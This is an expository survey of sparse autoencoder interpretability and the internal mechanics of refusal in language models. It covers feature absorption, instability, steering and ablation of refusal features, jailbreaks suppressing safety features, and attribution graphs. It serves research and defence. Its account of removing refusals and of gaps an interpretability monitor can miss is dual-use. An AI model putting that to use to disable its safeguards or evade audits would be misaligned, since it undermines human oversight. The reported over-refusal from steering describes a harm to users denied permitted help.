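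The number of concepts that researchers find depends partly on the size of the dictionary they choose. Suppose the activation is (5, 1) on texts about algebra and (5, −1) on texts about geometry. An SAE with one dictionary entry does best with a "mathematics" direction along (1, 0), which reconstructs both activations as (5, 0), with a squared error of 1 each. An SAE with two entries can have a direction for each topic and reconstruct both activations perfectly. One feature is active on each text in either case, so the larger dictionary is more accurate and equally sparse. It no longer contains a mathematics feature, although the language model hasn't changed.

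Splitting may be harmless if the pieces are sensible and someone can group them again. Absorption is worse, because it leaves gaps that are hard to see. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described it in *A is for Absorption*, using features for the first letter of a word. Suppose that (1, 0) represents "starts with S" and (0, 1) represents the word "short". On the word "short" both concepts are present, so the activation is (1, 1). The obvious dictionary describes it with two features:

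1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (1, 1)

But an SAE can also learn a single direction for "short" that includes its first letter:

1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (1, 1)

This uses one active feature instead of two and lowers the sum of the strengths from 2 to 1.41, so both kinds of sparsity penalty favour it. The "starts with S" feature now has to be inactive on "short", or the SAE's reconstruction would include the letter twice. An encoder can do this by giving the second entry a weight of −1, so that the feature's weighted sum is 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). The feature still looks like "starts with S" on the examples that activate it most strongly, but it now detects "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'".

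Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity would not fix it. The Arabic feature's gap at the prefix "al-" looks like another case. Such gaps could be dangerous in a safety monitor. A feature for harmful requests might be inactive on requests about one particular poison because a more specific feature had absorbed it, and anyone who checked only the examples that activate the general feature most strongly would miss the gap.

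The best-known fix is the Matryoshka SAE. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. The smallest might have 2,000 features and the next 8,000, including the first 2,000. Every dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The smallest has no room for a "short" feature, so its error would rise if "starts with S" failed to activate on that word. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, absorption fell and the features isolated concepts better, though reconstruction was slightly less accurate. Gemma Scope 2 uses this kind of training. The method reduces absorption but doesn't eliminate it, and researchers still choose the dictionary sizes, which influence how general the features are at each level.

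### Two runs, two dictionaries

The features an SAE learns can depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. About 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If the features were simply there in the language model to be found, the seed should not matter much.

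Some of the other 70% may be real concepts that one run found and another missed, since no dictionary has room for everything. That would make each dictionary incomplete but not wrong. Runs may also differ because several sets of directions fit the data equally well. If activations lie on a circle, as they do for the days of the week in some models, an SAE has to approximate the circle with a few straight directions. One run might place them at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another at 45, 135, 225 and 315. Neither set would correspond to separate units in the model.

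Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, turn the demand for stability into a definition. Take two SAEs, trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, with encoders f and f′ and decoder matrices D and D′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some reordering Π of the features, which may also flip their signs, makes both differences small:

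‖f(x) − Π f′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z  and  ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

The first condition requires the two SAEs to give almost every activation x nearly the same list of feature strengths, or code. The second requires them to have nearly the same dictionary. Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. The dictionary from the earlier example, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), illustrates why. The activation (1, 2) has two exact descriptions:

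1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2)

0.67 × (0, 1) + 1.67 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (1, 2)

Both descriptions use two features, so a TopK SAE's limit of two active features doesn't favor either one. Two researchers with identical dictionaries could report different concepts in the same text.

To rule this out, the features that a model uses together have to be distinct enough. The condition, which Nelson and colleagues adapt from the theory of signal recovery, is that the reconstruction has roughly the same length as the code:

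(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

δ is 0 when two features are at right angles, and 0.6 for the features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If two codes z and z′ give the same reconstruction, then D(z − z′) = 0. If the condition also holds for z − z′ with δ below 1, its left side gives (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖² ≤ 0, so z and z′ must be equal. Checking every combination of features would take far too long, so Nelson and colleagues check only the combinations that occur in real activations.

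They use this to design an "identifiable SAE". Among other changes, it allows negative strengths, so one entry can represent both a direction and its opposite, where ordinary SAEs often use two. In their experiments, two versions of it were more stable than a standard TopK SAE and reconstructed activations more accurately. This is the most principled fix so far, but it guarantees only that repeated runs agree. Nelson and colleagues say agreement is necessary for finding a model's true concepts, but they don't claim it is enough.

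The guarantee also assumes that, for any one feature, there is some chance that two texts share it and no other feature. A dictionary with both "starts with S" and "short" intact fails this requirement, because any two texts that share "short" also share "starts with S". A dictionary in which "short" has absorbed its first letter can meet it. The theory therefore does not rule out absorption, and every run could learn the same features with the same gaps.

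### SAEs trained on random networks

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on ordinary trained transformers with a control, SAEs trained on transformers with random parameters, which have learned no concepts. A language model described the features and scored the descriptions. The features looked about equally interpretable in both cases, and measures of reconstruction quality were broadly similar.

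When a random network receives real text, its activations still contain information about which token it is reading. An SAE can recover that structure and produce a feature for, say, the word "bank" that is easy to describe but has nothing to do with learning. The experiment therefore shows that good average scores for descriptions cannot support the claim that an SAE has found what the model learned. It does not show that features from trained models are meaningless. Features that respond to the same idea in several languages or in images, like those in Claude 3 Sonnet, are hard to explain as properties of the input tokens. Interventions are better evidence than description scores, as when activating the Arabic feature made the model write Arabic. Researchers could also train an SAE on a random network as a routine baseline and report how much better the trained model scores.

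### What the reconstruction leaves out

SAEs also fail to reproduce activations exactly, and the error makes the language model perform worse. In a widely read comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computation. Gao and colleagues had measured damage on this scale in GPT-4. To study circuits of features, researchers would have to insert SAEs at several layers, and the damage could build up.

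Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the change in loss on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, and in both cases the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 39%. But a model gets from 5.0 to 4.5 early in training, by learning common words and simple grammar, whereas getting from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more computation. An SAE that captured only half or a tenth of a model's concepts might therefore raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

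Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4, basically agreed in a reply. Neel Nanda agreed too, but cautioned that converting a loss into an amount of computation is difficult because researchers rarely know the right curve for the model. The exact figures are therefore uncertain. Later SAEs are better, but the missing part is still a problem for explaining rare behaviours. A concept that occurs in few texts adds little to the average error, so training is unlikely to give it an entry.

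### Whether one correct set of concepts exists

Better training can reduce splitting, absorption and instability, but it cannot recover a unique set of concepts if the model does not have one. For example, a model might represent an elephant as the sum of directions for "animal", "large" and "grey". One later component might respond to large things and another specifically to elephants. The model would then use both "large" and "elephant" as concepts, even though "large" is part of the sum that represents "elephant". A dictionary that lists "elephant" as its own entry leaves out the connection to size, while one that lists only the attributes leaves out the concept that the second component responds to. Deciding which description is better requires knowing what the later components do, and an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations gets no information about this.

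Recent experiments by John Hewitt of Columbia University challenge the more basic idea that a direction has a fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), he trained a single steering vector that makes a language model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it. If the direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should strengthen that concept, not change the task. He also found two vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, so they may push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. The results are still good evidence that later layers can respond to a direction in very non-linear ways, and that the name researchers give a feature at one strength may be wrong at another.

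SAEs and neurons can still be useful, because many applications do not need a unique set of units. To stop a model from switching into Chinese, for example, a researcher only needs to find one feature that works and check its side effects. In his reply to Bushnaq, Nanda guessed that SAEs could be a useful tool despite their flaws. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, though they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Researchers can test each of these uses directly, whether or not the units are the model's own.

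Showing that something is missing from a model is much harder. Suppose an auditor searches an SAE's dictionary for features related to deceiving users, finds none, and reports that the model does not represent deception. Training the SAE with a different random seed might have produced such a feature, a more specific feature might have absorbed the concept, or the concept might lie in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. To rule these out, the auditor would need a complete set of units that researchers can read, and neither neurons nor SAE features yet provide one.

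## What sparse autoencoders show about refusal

Researchers have found many SAE features that meet some of the conditions for a single refusal feature, but none that clearly meets them all. Such a feature would be active whenever the model refused and inactive whenever it answered, whatever the topic. Adding the feature's direction would make the model refuse, ablating it would stop refusals, and neither intervention would change much else.

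### Choosing and testing candidates

A dictionary has thousands of features, so researchers need a shortlist. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* ranks features by how often they are active on two sets of prompts:

score = (share of refused harmful requests on which the feature is active) − (share of answered harmless requests on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 28 of 32 refused requests and 4 of 32 answered ones scores 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. A feature that responds to question marks might be active on 90% of both sets, and would then score 0.

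The score ignores how strongly a feature is active, so a feature that is weakly active on every answered request and strongly active on every refused one would also score 0. Like the difference in means, the score cannot separate harm from refusal. The Qatar group reduced this problem by reading the features at the last token before the reply, where activations mainly reflect the model's decision.

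Other researchers start from the refusal direction and select the SAE features whose directions are closest to it. This can show what the direction is made of, but it tends to miss features that contribute to refusal in other ways.

To test whether high-scoring features cause refusal, researchers steer with them or ablate them, then compare the effect with that of doing the same with an equal number of random features.

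### A shared core of refusal features

For each of its 11 sets of prompts, the Qatar group averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features and steered the model with that average. At the highest steering strength in Gemma 2 9B, refusals rose from 50% to between 71% and 100% of harmful requests and between 65% and 100% of harmless ones, depending on the set. Random features had a much weaker and less regular effect. Ten features are therefore enough to reproduce the main effect of the refusal direction, including the refusal of harmless requests.

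The results were sometimes worse in Llama, where steering with the features for requests to assist with crimes raised refusals to 98% for harmless requests but only 59% for harmful ones. A feature that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests when researchers observe it may not help the model distinguish them when researchers add it to every prompt.

The group then compared the 1,000 highest-ranked features for each of the 11 sets, from a dictionary of 16,384. At the middle of the three layers they studied, 893 features were on all 11 lists, and the numbers were similar at the other two layers. The group calls these features a shared core. The remaining features belong to particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers or short replies saying that the model does not understand.

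The figure of 893 probably overstates the size of the core. Only a small share of an SAE's features are active on any one token, so many of the 1,000 can differ only slightly between refused and answered requests. Ten of the 11 sets also used the same pool of harmless prompts, so a feature that happened to be inactive on those prompts would be more likely to make all ten lists. The group describes the cut-off of 1,000 as a diagnostic. Stronger evidence for a core comes from a second test, in which the group rebuilt each difference-in-means direction from its highest-ranked features. The rebuilt directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals, which helps explain why directions that are far apart have such similar effects.

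The core is harder to describe than to detect. The group asked GPT-4 to name each feature from the 20 prompts that activated it most strongly, and the names changed with the prompts. GPT-4 named feature 550 "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data, but "Unsupported modality request", meaning a request involving something like audio or images, on requests that the model could not carry out. We can't tell from the names whether the feature responds to something that both kinds of request share, such as being likely to end in a refusal, or is polysemantic.

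### The feature that produces the opening word

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines the parts of one refusal direction more closely. It studies a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question because it does not know the answer. Qwen3 1.7B answered 235 of 784 questions correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and declined 147. Almost all refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

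Kazei used a linear probe on the last layer's activation to predict, before the model produced a word, whether it would decline or give a wrong answer. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only the question. Kazei then decomposed the probe's direction with a 32,768-feature SAE from the Qwen-Scope collection. Most of the main features concerned wording: official language, polite phrasing, apologies, the first person, and hedges about the present moment. One feature corresponded to the opening word "As".

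The opening-word feature was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of the wrong answers. When Kazei added its direction on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, all 30 replies would have opened like a refusal. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, yet the model did not apologise in them, and adding the feature's direction at similar strengths never produced an opening such as "Sorry". Its frequency alone would make the apology feature look like an excellent candidate for the refusal feature.

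The opening-word feature doesn't fully control refusal either. When Kazei steered with it, only about a third of the replies were refusals, and the rest gave an answer after the cautious opening. Forcing the model to start with the same word, without changing its activations, produced refusals at about the same rate. The feature therefore seems to work almost entirely by changing the first word.

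The opening-word feature and the probe's direction are about 81 degrees apart, even though adding either one produces the same opening. The probe's direction is the one that best distinguishes refusals from wrong answers, but most of that direction has no demonstrated effect on the reply.

This result needs some caution because the SAE was trained on the base version of the model and accounted for only half of the variation in the chat version's activations. Kazei's evidence for what the other wording features do is mostly correlational, and safety refusals may have a different structure. Still, the experiment shows that a direction can predict refusal well and control it when added, even though only a small part of the direction causes the effect.

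### Steering towards refusal with one feature

Developers would like to use refusal features to make models safer. In an early attempt in 2024, O'Brien and colleagues looked for features that were active when the small model Phi-3 Mini refused unsafe prompts, and turned them up while the model ran. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model refused more often, but that its general ability, including its MMLU score, fell substantially as the features were turned up further.

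He et al. applied the same selection method to their SAEs for Qwen3. They took one harmful request with a written refusal and looked for features that were active often and strongly on the words of the refusal. They then steered each model with a single feature. One of their tests was XSTest, which contains both unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. In Qwen3 4B, refusals of the unsafe requests rose from 68.5% to 95%, but refusals of the safe ones rose from 3.2% to 51.6%. The trade-off was better in the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, where refusals rose from 59.5% to 76% on unsafe requests and from 4.4% to 9.6% on safe ones.

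The over-refusal also extended beyond prompts designed to cause it. On a mixture that included ordinary instructions, Qwen3 4B's refusal rate on safe requests rose from 0.8% to 28.5%, which would make a chat service close to useless.

Steering with a random feature reduced refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero, which He et al. take as evidence that the choice of feature is critical. But they counted refusals by matching stock phrases, so refusals may have dropped mainly because the steering was strong enough to turn the replies into gibberish.

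### Steering with many features as a defence

Assogba and colleagues, most of them at Apple, argue that earlier attempts failed partly because they used too few features. They also chose features differently, by comparing SAE features on the words of a harmful request when it appeared alone and inside a jailbreak prompt, and keeping those that shifted consistently. While the model runs, their method moves those features back towards their values on the plain request.

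Assogba and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with 13 kinds of jailbreak, most of which they had not used to select the features. The closest baseline steered the same layer along an ordinary difference in means, computed from the same pairs of prompts. They compared the two methods on MMLU, fluency and IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. For a similar gain in safety, the SAE method preserved performance better in 11 of the 12 comparisons (three tests on four models) and tied in the other. Its advantage was especially large on unfamiliar jailbreaks in Llama.

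Effective protection usually required tens to hundreds of features, which is further evidence against a single refusal feature. As safety rose, the models consistently became worse at following instructions. This may be hard to avoid because many jailbreaks are instructions, and making a model less responsive to them may also make it less responsive to legitimate instructions. A fine-tuning baseline reached a higher maximum level of safety in three of the four models, though developers can't adjust its strength afterwards.

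Much of the benefit comes from the method of selection. When the group removed both the word matching and the statistical filter but still steered in the SAE's features, Llama became very safe but nearly useless. When they applied the matching to ordinary activations without an SAE, stronger steering no longer improved safety. This suggests that the SAE helps because it lets researchers leave out the parts of a difference that are unrelated to the jailbreak.

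### Are feature interventions really local?

The usual argument for steering with SAE features is that it changes one behaviour without affecting the others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, tested this by comparing interventions of equal size, where size means the change to an activation relative to its length. They found that even this comparison can be unfair, because if one method makes all of its changes at a single layer and the other spreads the same total over every layer, the second makes a much smaller change at each one.

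In experiments on weakening refusal in Gemma 2 9B, ablating sparse autoencoder (SAE) features at one layer looked more efficient than using a refusal direction at every layer. When Luo and colleagues restricted the direction to the same layer as the SAE, the direction looked more efficient. SAE ablation also looked more efficient in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but for those models they compared it only with using the direction at every layer.

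Intervening on sparse features can also damage a model's capabilities. Ablating a large set of random features in Gemma 2 9B reduced its score on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, from about 70% to 38%. Its MMLU score hardly changed, so a study that measured only MMLU would have missed the damage.

Luo and colleagues then tried to strengthen refusal in the same model, either by adding the refusal direction or by amplifying refusal features. The table shows how often the model still gave harmful answers and how well it did on GSM8K.

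| Size of change | Harmful answers: direction | Harmful answers: SAE features | GSM8K: direction | GSM8K: SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 90.8% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.24 | 36.3% | 17.3% | 67.1% | 51.3% |
| 0.30 | 29.1% | 11.7% | 67.5% | 39.8% |
| 0.47 | 14.2% | 0.4% | 67.7% | 4.1% |

At every size, the features suppressed more harmful answers than the direction did, but they also damaged the model's reasoning far more. Comparing the methods at the same level of safety is more useful to a developer. Reducing harmful answers to 30% with the direction lowered the model's score by 3 points on GSM8K and 1 point on MMLU, compared with 19 and 6 points with the features.

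The two groups tested different things, which may explain why this result appears to contradict Apple's. Luo and colleagues amplified features that lie close to the refusal direction, whereas Assogba and colleagues selected features that jailbreaks change. Their baselines also differed, since one was a direction computed from refusals and the other was computed from jailbreak prompts. Assogba and colleagues' three main tests for side effects did not include multi-step mathematics, where Luo and colleagues found the greatest harm. Neither study shows that SAE features are generally better or worse than a single direction for this purpose. A fair test would apply both selection methods to the same model and measure reasoning, instruction-following and over-refusal together.

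### Dormant features that become active

Redundancy is one reason why researchers have trouble finding a single refusal feature. Suppose that feature A normally has a strength of 2, and that feature B has a strength of 2 − A, or zero if that is negative. If the model refuses whenever A + B is at least 2, then:

normally: A = 2, B = 0, total 2, so the model refuses

without A: A = 0, B = 2, total 2, so the model still refuses

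without B: A = 2, B = 0, total 2, so the model still refuses

without both: total 0, so the model answers

Ablating either feature alone does not change the reply, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. A list of active features would not include feature B.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found this pattern in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They identified sets of SAE features that the models needed in order to refuse. Many of these features were inactive on the harmful prompts, including 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. Setting them to zero should therefore have had no effect, yet the intervention was much less effective when it left them out. The inactive features must therefore have become active once others were removed, which researchers call the hydra effect.

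Whether the dormant features are a backup system in any useful sense is less clear. Ablation produces activations that rarely or never occur in normal operation, and some features may become active just because of that. Most of the feature descriptions concerned programming constructs or punctuation, and only a minority concerned harm or violence. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the text used to generate the descriptions was unsuitable, or that the features represent general grammatical structure. In either case, a search for features with descriptions related to harm would have missed most of the ones that mattered.

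Researchers disagree about how much a single feature can matter. In Gemma 2 9B, Luo and colleagues found that ablating the highest-ranked features one at a time had almost no effect. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, used transcoders and found that ablating certain individual features ended a large share of the refusals in which those features were active. Specialised features, such as one for requests to disclose confidential information, had larger effects than one that covered nearly every kind of harm. Swain and Dutta suggest that few other features duplicate a specialised one. The strongest single-feature effect was smaller in their largest model, Qwen3 8B, than in the four smaller ones. Larger models may have more redundancy, which would explain the difference, but one model is little evidence for a trend.

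### Features that other features suppress

A feature can be inactive because the prompt is unrelated to it or because other features are suppressing it. Suppose a safety feature becomes active when its input exceeds 4. A plainly worded harmful request contributes 7 and other features subtract 2, so the input is 5 and the feature is active. If the same request appears inside a story, it still contributes 7, but features related to fiction might subtract 5, which leaves an input of 2 and keeps the feature inactive. In a list of activations, the suppressed feature would look the same as one unrelated to the request.

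Swain and Dutta looked for suppression of this kind in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They compared refused requests with reworded versions that asked for the same thing and succeeded as jailbreaks. In Qwen3 1.7B, one safety feature had four times as much suppression acting on it in the jailbreak, and its activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9. In Qwen3 8B, six of the ten features examined were more suppressed and less active in the jailbreak, while the other four became more active.

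Part of the fall in activation could come from how Swain and Dutta chose the prompts. For each feature, they started from refused requests that activated it especially strongly, so almost any rewording might have reduced its activation. Comparing successful jailbreaks with rewordings that failed would show how much of the change matters. Swain and Dutta also have causal evidence. When they strengthened the suppressing features without altering the prompt, the safety features became less active and the models refused less often. Strengthening random features had a much smaller effect.

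Restoring one suppressed feature to its earlier activation, or weakening the features that suppressed it, usually did not bring the refusal back. This fits the evidence that refusal depends on several features together, and it means a defence that repairs a single feature will probably fail.

Measuring suppression may be more useful for detecting harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe used how strongly the prompt drives each feature and how strongly other features suppress it. The probe scored 0.788 at distinguishing refused harmful requests from benign ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same features' activations scored 0.657, and the refusal direction scored 0.546. The refusal direction's score is surprisingly low, since other studies have separated harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly with a single direction. The probe's advantage over the activations is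 therefore more convincing than its advantage over the direction.

### What features add to the single direction

Steering with hundreds of features can amount to steering along one direction. In the method that Assogba and colleagues use, each selected feature i changes by a fixed amount cᵢ, and the SAE's reconstruction error stays in place. The new activation is

h + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_n d_n = h + v

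where d₁ to d_n are the features' directions. Because the amounts do not depend on the prompt, v is the same for every token. Raising the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 3 and 4, for example, is the same as adding the direction (3, 4). Developers can calculate v once and then discard the SAE, which makes the steering step 13 to 29 times faster. In this use, the SAE is a tool for choosing a better direction.

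Ablating or amplifying a feature, by contrast, changes the activation by an amount that depends on how active the feature is. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so in principle an intervention could affect only the prompts that involve a particular concept. No study has yet shown that refusal features are specific enough for this to work reliably.

Features are more useful for explaining why a single direction can control refusal. If many features, including dormant ones, add to the residual stream along roughly the same direction, ablating that direction at every layer removes all their contributions at once. Refusal could then depend on many redundant features and still be easy to control with one direction. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the safety features that Swain and Dutta ranked highest in Qwen3 8B tended to point away from the refusal direction,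 so they must contribute to refusal in some other way.

SAE features also divide refusal into parts that researchers can test separately, such as a shared core, particular topics and the choice of the first word. But a dictionary for one layer does not show how these parts are connected. The experiments described here do not show which features detect the harm in a request, how those features activate the core, or how the core raises the probability of "I can't". To answer these questions, researchers need to trace how one feature influences another from layer to layer.

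## Circuits, and the circuit behind refusal

Researchers represent a model's computation as a graph, in which the nodes are components such as attention heads, neurons or features, and the edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a part of this graph that produces a particular behaviour. If researchers have found the circuit for refusal, the rest of the model should hardly matter for refusing, and they can test this by switching the rest off.

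Much of what researchers know about finding and testing circuits comes from a task far simpler than refusal.

### Tracing a behaviour back through the model

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

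Wang and colleagues measured performance as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. They then used activation patching to find the heads behind this difference. For a single head, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the difference between the two scores.
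2. Run it on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, such as "After Anna and Peter reached the shop, Tom handed a drink to", and record the head's output.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the head's output with the one from step 2.
4. Measure how far the difference falls.

Both sentences have the same grammar, so the replacement mainly removes information about which names appear and which one is repeated. If the difference falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the head was supplying much of that information. A head can affect the model's output directly or through later heads. To separate these effects, the group used path patching, a variant that sends the head's replaced output along one chosen route and leaves the other routes unchanged.

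The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. A few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on it. These "name movers" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whichever name they attend to. Four earlier heads stop them from attending to "John", and those four depend on others that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, which together find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

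If the model relies on detecting repeated names, as the circuit suggests, it should make more mistakes when "Mary" also appears twice. Adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. Still, a correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the circuit than a good fit to the inputs used to find it.

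Finding a circuit by hand is slow. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm that goes backwards from the output through the connections and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Researchers still have to work out what the remaining connections do, and the size of the circuit depends on the threshold.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

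Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for a circuit. F(M) is the average score difference for the full model M, and F(C) is the average when only the circuit C is working. They switched off a component by replacing its output with its average output on sentences with unrelated names. The symbol "\\" means "without".

faithful: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

complete: |F(M \\ K) − F(C \\ K)| is small for every set K of components in C

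minimal: for every component v in C, some set K makes |F(C \\ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \\ K)| large

A faithful circuit performs like the full model, and a complete one still does so when researchers remove the same components from both. In a minimal circuit, every component affects performance in at least one situation.

Suppose a model has two routes to the right answer, A and B, and scores 1 if either route works. The circuit {A} also scores 1, so it is faithful. But if researchers remove A from both the model and the circuit, the model still scores 1 because of B, while the circuit scores 0. The circuit {A} is therefore not complete. The circuit {A, B} is complete. It is also minimal, because once B is gone, removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0.

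GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When the group removed all the name mover heads at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Similarly, dormant refusal features become active when researchers ablate the active ones.

The 26-head circuit reached 87% of the model's performance, and every head made some difference. It also passed tests of completeness in which Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the set K of removed heads that gave the worst result, the gap between model and circuit reached 3.09, almost as large as the original score difference. The sets found this way usually mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers had no explanation for them.

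They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some heads that work against the right answer. Its score differed from the model's by no more than 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. The simpler circuit was more faithful, even though it omitted parts that the group knew were involved. Faithfulness is the easiest standard to measure, but judging circuits by it alone can lead researchers to choose the worse explanation.

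Even the larger circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP active, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

### Attribution graphs

An attention head or an MLP layer does many jobs, so a circuit of such components can show where a model computes refusal without showing which concepts are involved. Features are more specific, but they are difficult to connect into a circuit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, which can make a circuit of features too large to handle. They propose transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer with a few active features at a time.

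Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this into a method for explaining a model's output on one prompt. They first train a cross-layer transcoder and use its features in place of all the model's MLPs. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The substitute is far from perfect. In a smaller test model, the best one agreed with the original on the next token only 50% of the time. (The test used tokens that the original predicted correctly but without high confidence.)

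To close this gap, the group adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLPs. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each token, at their values in the original model. The corrected substitute then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work the same way.

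If researchers hold the attention patterns and a few other quantities fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is its activation times a constant weight. The input to a feature is the sum of the influences on it. For example, a "making a bomb" feature might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "bomb" feature, 3 × 1 = 3 from a "make" feature and 1 from an error term. Researchers could then account for 5 of the 6 units and trace those two features further back, but they couldn't trace the error term, because it has no inputs.

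The resulting attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. An algorithm therefore prunes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand.

Because the graph describes the substitute, researchers finish by intervening on the original model. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". It also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

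Broader tests gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the activations in both models, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly in later layers. Short stretches of a graph are therefore more reliable than long chains.

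Researchers outside Anthropic can also use the method. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, several groups have re-implemented it, and one open-source version supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a harmful request

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's refusals usually begin with "I", so the paper traces the influences on that word. When a user asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for dangerous weapon requests. The features for dangerous weapon requests and others that respond to the conversation format then activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusals,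 which raises the probability of "I".

The researchers tested a similar chain more closely on a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Mixing the two produces a toxic gas, and the model refuses the request. It will advertise either one alone, so neither word is enough to cause the refusal. In the graph, features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products activate harmful-request features, which activate refusal features.

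*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that ablating the features for the danger in this chain made the model comply. Ablating the harmful-request features made it write a safety warning instead of an advertisement. In the second case, the model still had the information about the danger, but that information no longer led to a refusal. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

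Lindsey and colleagues also looked at connections that do not depend on one prompt. Features for specific harms, such as blackmail or assassination, feed into general harmful-request features. The specific features are active mostly on ordinary text, while the general ones are active mostly in conversations. They suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these to a general category of harmful requests.

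This is plausible, and it fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that base models already have a version of the refusal direction. The group found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on ordinary text, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A dictionary learns features that are common in its training text, and refusals are rare in ordinary text, so refusal features could be missing from the dictionary even if the model represents them.

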